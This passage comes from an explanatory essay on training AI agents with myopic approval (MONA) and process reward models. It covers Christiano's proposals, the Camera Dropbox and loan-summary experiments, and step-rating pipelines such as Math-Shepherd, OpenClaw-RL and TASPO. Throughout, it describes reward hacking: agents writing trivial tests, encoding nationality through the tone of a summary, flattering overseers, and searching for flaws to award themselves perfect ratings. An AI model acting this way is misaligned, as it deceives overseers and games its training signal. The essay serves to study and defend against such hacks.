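These assistants could use up much of the saving. The 99% shortcut doesn't apply to them, so the challenger checks every suggestion they make and can send any of them to Hugh. If each review draws on five suggestions from assistants, and the challenger objects to one in ten, each review leads on average to half a further review, and Hugh's total doubles. With more than ten suggestions per review, new reviews would arrive faster than he could finish them. The Arbital essay gives no estimate of this extra work, but presumably, to preserve the saving,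 the challenger would have to object rarely or the assistants' tasks would have to be much easier to judge than the original one.

Christiano pointed out that someone could write the code for this protocol straight away, though he didn't expect it to match the best systems in most domains. Its performance depends largely on whether the proposer can explain its suggestions nearly as well as it can make them. He gave the example of a program that flies a drone. Training it on how well it flies seems much easier than getting it to explain to a person why a motor command is right at a given moment.

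Christiano also withdrew a safeguard from an earlier version, in which a slightly less intelligent program filtered the learners' output before Hugh saw it. He had realised that the learners might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limits would guarantee nothing. He remarked that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

### People already rate with the future in mind

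MONA asks the overseer for a forecast, which may sound like an unusual thing to ask of a rater. But earlier research on human trainers suggests that people's feedback often includes one. MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), argue that a good model of such feedback is the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

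advantage of action a in state s = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it acts as usual from state *s* onwards. If the car program can normally expect £1,000 and a better advertisement raises this to £1,050, the advertisement has an advantage of £50. Once the program writes such advertisements every time, V rises to £1,050 and the advantage of writing another one falls to zero. This fits the observation that trainers tend to praise a decision that improves on the agent's recent ones and criticise one that is worse, which *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives as the original motivation for the model.

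MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. Policy-gradient methods often use an estimate of the advantage as the score in the weight update, and COACH uses the person's feedback instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for deep networks in which the feedback is −1, 0 or 1, so it sets little more than the direction of the update. The program also has to estimate which action the person was reacting to, and if the estimate is wrong, the feedback is applied to the wrong step. The original COACH assumed a delay of six timesteps, or 0.2 seconds, between the action and the feedback, while the deep version used one timestep of just over a second.

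Others had already tried training agents myopically on human feedback. According to the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), Dorigo and Colombetti set the discount factor to zero in 1994. Knox and Stone later built TAMER, which fits a model to a trainer's feedback, and in 2012 they compared discount factors for it. Farquhar and colleagues cite that 2012 work as showing that an agent can optimise human feedback myopically, but note that none of this research was about reward hacking.

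An action's advantage is its Q-value minus V(s). Because V(s) is the same for every action in a given state, a myopic agent gets the same average update from advantages as from Q-values. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything afterwards. MONA's score has the same two parts, except that the overseer supplies the estimate of what comes afterwards.

Advantages also average to zero over the agent's own choices, because they measure departures from its usual behaviour. If Hugh's feedback were exactly the advantage, the feedback on later steps would average zero whatever the agent did now, so adding it to an earlier action's score would only add noise. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* uses this zero average to prove that a variant of COACH that also credits earlier actions with later feedback still converges.

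Ordinary RL can be harmful even if the feedback comes from people. Their ratings are only roughly like advantages, and even an exact advantage would not be safe, because it depends on what the agent will actually do next. Once a coding agent has learned to exploit trivial tests, writing such tests raises its expected return, so an exact advantage would reward writing them. The danger therefore depends on whose next moves the overseer has in mind when rating a step, and on whether he sees how those moves turn out.

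### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the most cautious one, Hugh predicts how he would finish the task himself after the agent's step, and bases his approval only on whether he expects the step to help him. If the car program drafts an advertisement, he imagines answering the replies and haggling with the buyers. A multi-step hack can earn approval only if Hugh would carry out the rest of it himself. But the program gets no credit for an opening that only a much better negotiator could use. The exact approval in Camera Dropbox was similar, but used a single-box policy in place of Hugh.

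It is usually easier to judge a plan than to come up with it and carry it out. So Hugh can instead predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. His rating then also depends on his understanding of the agent's abilities. A hack can return if he foresees that a step will lead to a high score and approves it without working out why. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting usefulness will often be the right choice, and they classify the ratings in their language-model experiments as predictions of this kind.

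However, the instructions for those ratings barely mention the future. The model that rated tests had to work out the correct answer for each one and compare it with the test's expected answer. The loan monitor graded each summary from 0 (no trace of nationality) to 10 (nationality as part of the advice), and the training program multiplied the grade by −0.1. Neither rater had to predict how the agent's next step would go. Most of the foresight came from the designers, who had decided that correct tests and neutral summaries were worth having.

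Hugh can also delegate the prediction to someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the task will go. The rating then reflects what the traders know, so the agent can get approval for plans that only they understand. But the traders may not share Hugh's aims. In the loan task, an agent scores higher by passing on the nationality in a hidden form than by ignoring it. A trader who spots the hidden signal makes money by betting on the higher score and has no reason to tell Hugh about it. Hugh sees that the market confidently predicts a high score, and he approves without learning that the score depends on a hack.

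In all the constructions so far, the overseer rates an action before its consequences occur. Hugh could instead finish the task himself, in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and base his approval on the reward he gets. This rules out any hack that he would be very unlikely to complete, but not one that he might complete without noticing. If the agent's notes on the car leave out the faulty gearbox, Hugh may sell the car in good faith for £300 more and so reward the omission. The agent can also learn to word its notes to steer him.

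If the agent, rather than Hugh, finishes the task in the simulator, almost all the protection disappears. With a perfect simulator, the agent has much the same incentives as under ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, it has no incentive to use hacks that rely on features of the real world that the simulator lacks. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer could get the same benefit by running ordinary RL inside the simulator.

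At the far end of the list, Hugh lets the agent finish the task in the real world, observes the final reward and assigns credit to each step as ordinary RL would. The procedure still has the form of myopic training on approval, but it is now ordinary RL, so every multi-step hack is possible again.

The order reflects only the risk of multi-step hacks. Seeing the outcome may help against flattery, which needs a single step. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Pleasant advice may look much worse once the overseer sees where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues would still keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving the overseer better tools. Their preference makes most sense for systems that can plan further ahead than people can follow. A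 company whose chatbot answers one question at a time and flatters its users has more reason to show overseers simulated outcomes.

Outcomes can also affect ratings indirectly, through the overseer's experience. Hugh bases his forecasts on what has happened before, as a research team or a trader would. If advertisements that omit faults have usually sold well, an overseer who relies on the sales record may approve the next one without asking why they sell. MONA's rule excludes only the outcome of the action under review. The outcomes of earlier actions can still influence the agent, but more slowly and through the overseer's judgement. This offers some protection, but only if the overseer tries to understand why a pattern holds.

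The designer can leave outcomes out of a rating, and can also spend as much effort on it as the task deserves. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from tournaments or whole research projects, which can be used in training even when they would take too long for a user. The agent could also explain why its step is a good idea before the overseer rates it. This creates no new incentive to plan across steps, but it gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad step.

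### Noisy, played-out and learned approval

Besides the ratings in their main language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tried an accurate forecast, the same forecast with random errors, and approval that comes from playing the task out. They leave comparing all six constructions in a realistic setting to future work.

The experiment on forecasts used Camera Dropbox. Exact approval was the value of each position under the best policy for an ideal reward, which gives +1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for each further box. Random errors from a normal distribution centred on zero were then added to the approval. The more noise there was, the further ahead the agent had to look to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well and did not hack.

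Noise does so much damage at short horizons because a single move makes little difference to the reward. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so a position one move closer to the goal is worth only about 0.01 more. In one condition, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, which means an agent that looks one step ahead can hardly tell a useful move from a useless one. If it can look far enough ahead to reach the reward of 1 for a box, it can aim for a gain larger than the typical noise.

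The agent hacked more with very noisy approval than with no approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't explain this in detail. One plausible reason is that random errors will sometimes lead the overseer to overrate a position in which a box blocks the camera, and once the agent is there, its horizon may be long enough to cover the rest of the hack. If so, a designer with a very poor overseer might be safer without one, although the agent would then need a longer horizon to learn the task.

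These errors were also random, so they did not tend to favour the hack. A human overseer would probably make systematic mistakes, such as overrating whatever looks thorough, and a trained agent can learn to exploit them. The results with noise are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with such an overseer.

To test played-out approval, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the language model read it and decided whether to accept the application. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. They trained the agent myopically, as before. They describe this method as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent gains nothing by coordinating with its later self.

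Hacking quickly returned, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to that tone. Swapping the nationality, as in the main experiment, changed the decisions. This worked without a prearranged code because the frozen model already treated a gloomy summary as a reason to reject.

In the training data, the correct answer is to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The agent trained with ordinary RL summarised the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. One applicant is a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the agent described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the teacher was English, it wrote that they left very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful thought. In other cases, the agent made a fairly good application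 look weak by stressing that it contained no credit history, although none of the applications did. Each of these remarks is defensible by itself, so a monitor that looks for mentions of nationality finds nothing to penalise.

A person finishing the task from such a summary would probably react to its tone too. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about the construction in which Hugh completes the task himself, even if he is honest and careful. The same caution applies to a popular automatic method of rating steps, which continues from each step many times and counts how often the final answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA rules out several methods that build step ratings from outcomes, some of which appear in the next section.

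The remaining evidence is about approval that a program learns from examples, as it would have to in any large-scale system. Heath produced this kind of approval for Camera Dropbox by training two classifiers. Given the time, the position and the move, one predicts the probability that the agent will end up behaving as intended, and the other predicts the probability that it will end up hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Heath varied the number of training examples, the horizon, and the calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

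| | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows repeat the original team's released data. The last row comes from a small pilot by Heath, an independent researcher. No run in the pilot lasted longer than 3,072 steps, which is less than a third of one per cent of the original training. Heath ran most configurations only once. The best run used 512 examples and a horizon of one step.

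The agent's 0% hacking rate is weak evidence of safety. It did neither the intended task nor the hack in about 88% of episodes, and its average return was −0.363. An agent that uses all 50 moves without pushing in a box gets −0.50, so this one had learned very little. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The hack, blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, takes more skill than the intended task of pushing in one.

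The 11.9% is also weak evidence that learned approval makes agents incompetent. The agent with exact approval trained for several hundred times as many steps, and might have done just as badly after 1,536 steps. Testing whether the classifiers caused the poor performance would require training with exact and learned approval for the same number of steps, preferably close to a million, and repeating each run several times. Heath lists longer training and repeated runs among the remaining gaps.

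Even if a long run succeeded, this way of learning approval would still rely on a classifier that needs examples a person or program has already labelled as hacks. Labelling is easy in a small grid world, where a program can count the boxes in the hole, but MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks nobody knows how to recognise. A fairer test would train the approval model only on an overseer's opinions of individual moves, including mistaken ones, without labels showing which episodes ended in a hack.

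## Step ratings in the training of language models

Heath's classifiers rated moves on a small grid. Developers of language models train step-rating programs on a much larger scale, first for school mathematics and more recently for agents that browse, write code and call tools. Most of these developers want more correct answers and have no particular interest in myopia. One of the earliest pipelines nevertheless came close to MONA, while several later ones resemble it only superficially.

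### Marking a solution line by line

Suppose a dealer buys a car for £800, spends £150 on repairs and sells it for £1,200, and a language model has to work out the profit. It writes one step per line: the total cost is £950, so the profit is £250. In process supervision, a person or a program labels each line as correct or incorrect. The developer uses the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), usually another language model, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines as

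pₜ = PRM(question and steps 1 to t−1, step t)

where pₜ is the probability that step t is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict only whether the final answer is correct.

*OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit, puts a marker after every step and trains the process reward model (PRM) to predict a plus or a minus right after the marker. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the PRM assigned to the true label. If the PRM gives a plus a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the step is correct and about 2.3 when it is incorrect, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

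A developer can use the finished PRM to choose among solutions without changing the language model's weights. The language model writes many solutions, the PRM scores them, and the one with the best score becomes the answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores each solution by its lowest step score, so a solution with step scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 beats one with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, although the second has the higher average. The developer can also train the language model using the PRM's scores as rewards.

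One argument for this work was safety. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cites them for the worry that training purely on outcomes may produce strategies that people find hard to understand. Uesato, who had also led the work on decoupled approval, and his colleagues add that a person has to understand a task to pick out good reasoning steps. Steps that people can follow may later help them notice when a system is using deception to reach an attractive result.

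They tested both kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 70-billion-parameter model. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data as unreliable, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

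In the run called PRM-RL, the model proposed 96 candidates for the next step. The program kept the candidate that the PRM rated highest, continued from there, and later fine-tuned the model on the chosen steps. Each step was its own episode, so no step earned credit for a later one, and no reward depended on the final answer. This applies MONA's credit rule through selection and imitation instead of a policy gradient. In the comparison run, ORM-RL, the program chose among 96 whole solutions by the ORM's score.

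| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL from five worked examples | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, no RL | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM-RL | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM-RL | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In each row, a reward model also picked the final answer from 96 samples, with a PRM used in the second and fourth rows and an ORM in the others. The model that learned from final answers, with almost no human reasoning to imitate, often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. There is no real difference between ORM-RL and PRM-RL, since the annotators' disagreements alone could move the last column by about 3 points either way. So on grade-school arithmetic, giving up credit for later steps did almost no harm. But neither kind of RL had much room to improve the model, because imitation and ranking had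 already brought the error down to 14.1%.

Lightman and colleagues used about 80 times as many labels as Uesato's team in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes their dataset, PRM800K, as 800,000 human labels (positive, negative or neutral) on steps that GPT-4 wrote for MATH, a set of competition problems. In a sample of 1,152 of these steps, 11.2% contained an error. On MATH, Lightman's PRM was clearly better than an ORM at picking out correct solutions. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that Uesato's team saw little difference because GSM8K problems need fewer steps, so the final answer already provides most of the information that step labels would.

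Newer models have surpassed both sets of results. The best error rate on GSM8K in 2022 was 12.7%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.2% for a model a tenth of the size that takes a majority vote over eight samples. The paper also compares judges on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first faulty step in a solution or declare the solution sound. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 out of 100. A newer 4-billion-parameter model without that training scores 63.8 when asked to check the steps, and OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9.

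### Labels from roll-outs

People who can mark competition mathematics are expensive, so developers looked for labels that a program could produce. *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a second model, called the completer, continues the solution from that step eight times. The hard label marks the step as good if at least one of these continuations, or roll-outs, reaches the known answer. The soft label is the share of roll-outs that reach it.

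Suppose the solution about the car begins with "800 + 150 = 850". Most continuations will subtract 850 from 1,200 and get £350, but sometimes the completer will redo the sum and get £250. If it does so one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight roll-outs is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the hard rule would label the false sum as good more often than not. The soft rule would give it 0.1 on average. The researchers trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit the standard training program for language models, and they accept some noise in exchange for not needing annotators.

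Math-Shepherd trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, using PPO with a score from a process reward model (PRM) at the end of every step. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one reward at the end of the solution, reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added about two percentage points on each benchmark.

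Each of these labels belongs to a single step but contains information about the outcome. The soft label estimates how often the completer will reach the right answer from that step. In the terms of the previous section, it is a Q-value, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the completer making the remaining moves. A PRM trained on such labels isn't given the steps that follow the one it is scoring, but it has learned to predict how they will turn out. If the program that checks answers had a flaw, steps that helped the completer exploit it would get high labels, even if nobody understood why they helped. Similarly, the hidden signal about nationality came back in the loan task when a frozen copy of the model made the decision.

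The definition of a correct step can hide the difference between sound reasoning and reasoning that merely reaches the right answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work never formally defined step correctness, and proposes two axioms: the answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. Together they imply that a step is correct when at least one correct solution contains it, which is close to the hard rule with unlimited roll-outs. The second axiom also rules out reaching a right answer through a faulty step, which Uesato and colleagues had found happened 12.4% of the time in one of their models. This is a convenient simplification for a developer who only wants right answers, but it excludes the cases that matter most to an overseer.

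Roll-out labels also seem to produce PRMs that are worse at finding errors. In the ProcessBench comparison by Fan and colleagues, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 28.9, while one trained from the same base model on human labels scores 56.5. On the hardest problems, the scores are 7.7 and 44.3. The two datasets differ in more than their labels, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

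Later work has mostly refined the roll-outs. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search, which uses roll-outs more selectively, as the most effective way to produce labels at scale. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, then trains a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. A proof checker can reject a line without knowing whether the proof eventually succeeds, so its labels are automatic but don't depend on the outcome. This only works where someone can write the rules for a valid step into a program.

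### Why DeepSeek set step ratings aside

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning without a process reward model (PRM). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes the rewards as simple rules. A program compared the answer with the known one or ran the code, and checked that the output had the right format.

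The team had tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the project and given up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model to keep ahead of the hacking complicates the pipeline.

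DeepSeek did use some rewards on intermediate text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, trained with RL alone, that mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the results slightly worse. A final stage of RL used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

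Defining a step has become less of a problem since developers turned to agents, because a tool call or a reply from the environment marks where a step ends. Judges have also become much better at telling good steps from bad ones in mathematics. The objection about hacking still applies, even to a MONA agent with a learned overseer. The agent can learn to write steps that a fixed overseer overrates, and MONA does not prevent such single-step hacks, so the overseer would need the same retraining.

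### Learning to find faults from verdicts alone

Judges have improved partly because a model can learn to find faulty steps without training on step labels. In TIPS, a method from Fan and colleagues, the judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. That is higher than the score of every trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters, and slightly lower than o1-mini's.

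The explanation is that a judge who checks each line is more often right about the whole, so RL reinforces the checking. Fan and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(verdict) − H(error) − H(verdict | steps)

H measures uncertainty in bits, given what the judge can tell from the solution before it starts to reason. Suppose that at this point either verdict is equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that after reasoning the judge errs 5% of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits. In mathematics, someone who knows which steps are correct can nearly always tell whether the answer is correct. The last term is then close to zero, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps still left 0.6 bits of uncertainty about success, the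 bound would drop to 0.11 bits.

Two further results support the explanation. When the team removed the written reasoning and asked for labels alone, the gain on ProcessBench fell from 13.9 points to 0.7. The method also helped much less on agent tasks, where a run can fail because of something the agent never did. On these tasks, the same reasoning model correctly identified the first error in 43.7% of cases before training and 49.1% after.

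The method can also fail in a way that a developer who tracks only the verdicts would miss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model less prone to checking, kept improving at verdicts, but its step labels peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong.

Uesato and colleagues noticed something similar in 2022, when their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had been trained on. However, a judge of this kind learns to recognise steps that make the measured outcome worse. If the outcome measure rewards a hack, its steps do not count as faults, and verdict training does not teach the judge to flag them.

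RL also leaves step scores behind in the agent itself. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a trained model with the model it started from:

advantage of action a = β × log(probability after RL / probability before RL)

Here β is how strongly training penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. If RL raised the probability of a tool call from 10% to 30%, the call's advantage is 1.1β. The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained policy. For each task, the team combined the token scores in whichever way worked best. They found these scores could pick out successful runs better than dedicated reward models. But the scores reflect the preferences that RL instilled, so a well-learned hack would score highly.

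### Judges that see what happened next

Neither human labels nor roll-outs suit agents very well. Oh and colleagues point out that after sending an email or deleting a file, an agent cannot go back and try eight other continuations. And while a line of algebra is right or wrong by itself, developers of agents have had to estimate an action's correctness from its eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

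Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use the environment's response. After each action, a judge model sees the action and the next state, such as the output of a command, an error message or the user's reply. It votes +1, 0 or −1, and the training program asks it several times. For agents that operate a terminal, use a graphical interface, fix software or call tools, the reward for step t is

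outcome + (vote 1 + … + vote m) / m

The program compares this reward with the rewards that other attempts at the same task received at the same step number. It doesn't add votes on later steps to a step's reward, but it does give every step in a run the run's outcome.

The team compared this with training on the outcome alone. A tool-calling agent scored 0.25 rather than 0.19 on competition mathematics after 250 training steps, and an agent for graphical interfaces scored 0.33 rather than 0.31 after 120. The second gain is small, and the team measured it on tasks the agent had trained on. Hosting the judge takes extra computing power.

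If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the judge's votes can outweigh the outcome. A step that the judge rejects in every vote earns 1 − 1 = 0 in a successful run, while a step that it approves in every vote earns 0 + 1 = 1 in a failed one. The judge can therefore influence what the agent learns, but it rates each step after seeing the response, and a passing test counts in the step's favour. An agent that writes trivial tests gives the judge a reason to approve when they all pass.

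Wang and colleagues also train personal assistants, treating each turn as a separate sample with no outcome added. The judge reads the user's next message, and if the user repeats the request, the reply probably failed. When the message contains a correction, the program turns it into a hint and trains the model towards what it would have written with the hint. The assistant learned three simulated users' preferences in an average of about 10 sessions with votes and hints combined, compared with 14 for votes alone and 30 for hints alone. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, which a responsible overseer might not want.

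### When step rewards leave the best action unchanged

Adding step rewards can change which action is best, and a developer who trusts the outcome measure will want to avoid that. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. For every history h (everything the agent has done and seen so far),

best actions under the step rewards ⊆ best actions under the outcome

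An action is best under the step rewards if it begins the highest-scoring continuation, counting all remaining step rewards. Every action that is best under the step rewards must also be best for the outcome. A tie can violate this condition, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions may take the one with the worse outcome.

OpenClaw-RL's sum does not guarantee this. If one action succeeds 60% of the time with an average vote of 0, and another succeeds 50% of the time with an average vote of 0.3, their totals are 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent learns the less successful action. Wu, Wang and Yao say that scores based only on the latest observation are especially risky, because earlier evidence may have changed which action is right.

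They recommend an older technique called potential-based shaping. The developer assigns every state a value Φ, with zero for the end of the episode, and adds the change in Φ to the agent's reward at each step. Suppose Hugh values the start of the sale at 0.5, an honest advertisement at 0.7 and a misleading one at 0.2. The agent receives +0.2 for the honest advertisement and −0.3 for the misleading one. When the episode ends and Φ drops to zero, the agent loses 0.7 on the honest path and 0.2 on the misleading one. The extra rewards total −0.5 on both paths, so the sale price alone determines which is better. These rewards can speed up learning without changing the best policy.

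Under ordinary RL, then, Hugh's low rating of the misleading advertisement cancels out. Under myopic credit it does not, because the later loss isn't credited to the first step, so the agent compares only +0.2 with −0.3 and the ratings decide its choice. MONA is designed to break the condition whenever the overseer disapproves of the action that would score best. Whether that is a flaw or a benefit depends on how much the developer trusts the outcome measure.

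Two agent pipelines from 2026 give the outcome clear priority over step ratings. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a common form of RL that compares each attempt at a task with the average of its group and gives every step in the attempt the same credit. Its method, TASPO, only redistributes this credit among the steps. A program extracts advice from the group's successful attempts and keeps whatever fits the full record of the attempt being scored. The model then recalculates how likely it would have been to take each action if it had seen the advice. Actions that the advice makes more likely get a larger share of the credit in a successful attempt and a smaller share of the blame in a failed one.

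The weights are always positive and average one. If an attempt has a credit of +1, a well-supported action might get 1.2 and a poorly supported one 0.8; if the credit is −1, they might get −0.8 and −1.2. With the same number of attempts and updates, TASPO beat plain GRPO in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 10.6 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.2 points for the largest model on search questions to 27.4 points for the smallest model on household tasks in a text-based simulator.

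A second comparison shows why the team kept the outcome as the main training signal. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate how it acts when given advice scored 28.1% on the household tasks, against 74.2% for GRPO and 86.3% for TASPO. Its score on search questions fell from 31.7% to zero.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, explain how such a collapse can happen. When they gave a search agent snippets of evidence for each question, it needed an average of 3.5 turns instead of 17.7. An agent that imitates this behaviour learns to stop searching, so it does badly when it isn't given the evidence. In their method, SSPO, the outcome again determines the direction of every update. The informed version of the model determines only the size, and only in failed runs. An agent trained with SSPO for 100 steps did better than one trained with GRPO for 200, though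 each step took about 5% more computation.

Under this arrangement, the overseer cannot veto a step in a successful run. Because TASPO's weights are positive, training reinforces every step in such a run to some degree, however little support the step has. An agent that writes ten trivial tests and then passes them all has succeeded, so training will reinforce writing trivial tests. SSPO does not adjust successful runs at all.

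### Three questions about a pipeline

A pipeline trains an agent on approval in the strict sense if the judge does not see the consequences of a step, earlier steps get no credit for later rewards, and the pipeline adds no outcome reward. The first condition must also apply to the source of the judge's labels, because otherwise a PRM that has learned to predict roll-outs would satisfy it.

| Pipeline | Judge sees consequences | Later reward reaches earlier steps | Outcome reward added | Approval-directed |
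|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA, coding task | No | No | Last step only | Yes |
| PRM-RL, Uesato and colleagues | Annotators did | No | No | Nearly |
| ORM-RL, Uesato and colleagues | Yes, in its labels | Yes | Through the ORM | No |
| Step-by-step PPO, *Math-Shepherd* | Yes, in its labels | Yes, as PPO normally works | Through the labels | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning | No step judge | Yes | Yes | No |
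| Agents, *OpenClaw-RL* | Next state | Yes, the outcome | Yes | No |
| Personal assistants, *OpenClaw-RL* | User's reply | No | No | Nearly |
| TASPO and SSPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ranking solutions with a PRM, as Lightman's team did, does not appear in the table because it trains no agent.

The personal assistants come close to MONA because the judge looks only one message ahead. If the user's reply counts as the immediate reward for the turn, the set-up is almost MONA without the overseer's forecast. Flattery would still be rewarded, as with other myopic agents.

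Outcomes influenced PRM-RL in several ways. The annotators could see the reference solution and how the model's solution ended. Because there were few step labels, the team started the PRM from the weights of the ORM, which had been trained on final answers. They also chose among five rounds of training by final-answer error. A stricter version would show annotators only the steps so far, start the PRM from a model without outcome training, and end training when the ratings stop improving.

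For school arithmetic, these changes would probably make little difference, since anyone can check that 800 + 150 is 950 without knowing how the solution ends. They would matter more for an agent's plan, because an annotator who knows that the plan worked may find it hard to rate its first step as bad.

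## Training an internal representation on approval

The judges in the previous section all rated visible output, such as a line of algebra, a tool call or a reply to a user. The network that produces this output also builds internal representations, which a rating affects only indirectly, through backpropagation. This is true even of MONA, because training on the rating within each step still adjusts the whole network.

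Christiano gives one reason to want more than this in the Arbital essay that describes the proposer and the challenger. Suppose a network, while choosing its next action, searches for a security flaw that would let it give itself a perfect rating. Hugh would disapprove of the search if he could see it, but he sees only the resulting action. Christiano would not expect the agent to run such a search if its internal processes were organised to maximise Hugh's approval of them. But gradient descent works backwards from the desired output, so in a sense it always optimises external behaviour. He asks whether an overseer's feedback could adjust internal processes instead, perhaps in a system of separate modules, and leaves the question open.

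### The captioner's code

Suppose the image captioner from *Learning representations* encodes each picture as 500 numbers. If it were trained on approval, Hugh would rate those numbers, and the captioner would learn to produce numbers he rates highly instead of numbers that lead to good captions.

If the network needs a million pictures and Hugh spends ten seconds rating each code, the ratings would take him about 2,800 hours. The encoder also changes during training, so his ratings of early codes may be of little use for later ones. Christiano thought that even trying this with methods that need so much data would require technical progress. A program that predicts Hugh's ratings would reduce the number he has to make, provided he can give it sensible ratings to learn from.

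But Hugh can't tell a good list of 500 numbers from a bad one. Even knowing what the numbers stand for would not be enough, because a code could record every object's position correctly and still be a poor choice if good captions depend mostly on what the objects are doing.

### Why memory makes the problem pressing

The captioner discards its code after scoring the captions, but an agent with persistent state may not use a code until much later. The obvious shortcut is to make an exception for memory. Hugh would still rate each action, and his approval of later actions would train the stored code.

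Christiano prefers to train the stored state on approval too, partly because the exception could in principle cause problems. He doesn't say which problems, but the loan task from the MONA experiments suggests one. The summary is a small piece of persistent state, and the agent learned to encode nationality in it when the reward for the decision also trained the summary. An exception for memory would allow the same thing in a code that Hugh can't read. The car program's code for a buyer would come to contain whatever makes Friday's actions score well, possibly including which of Hugh's habits make him easy to please.

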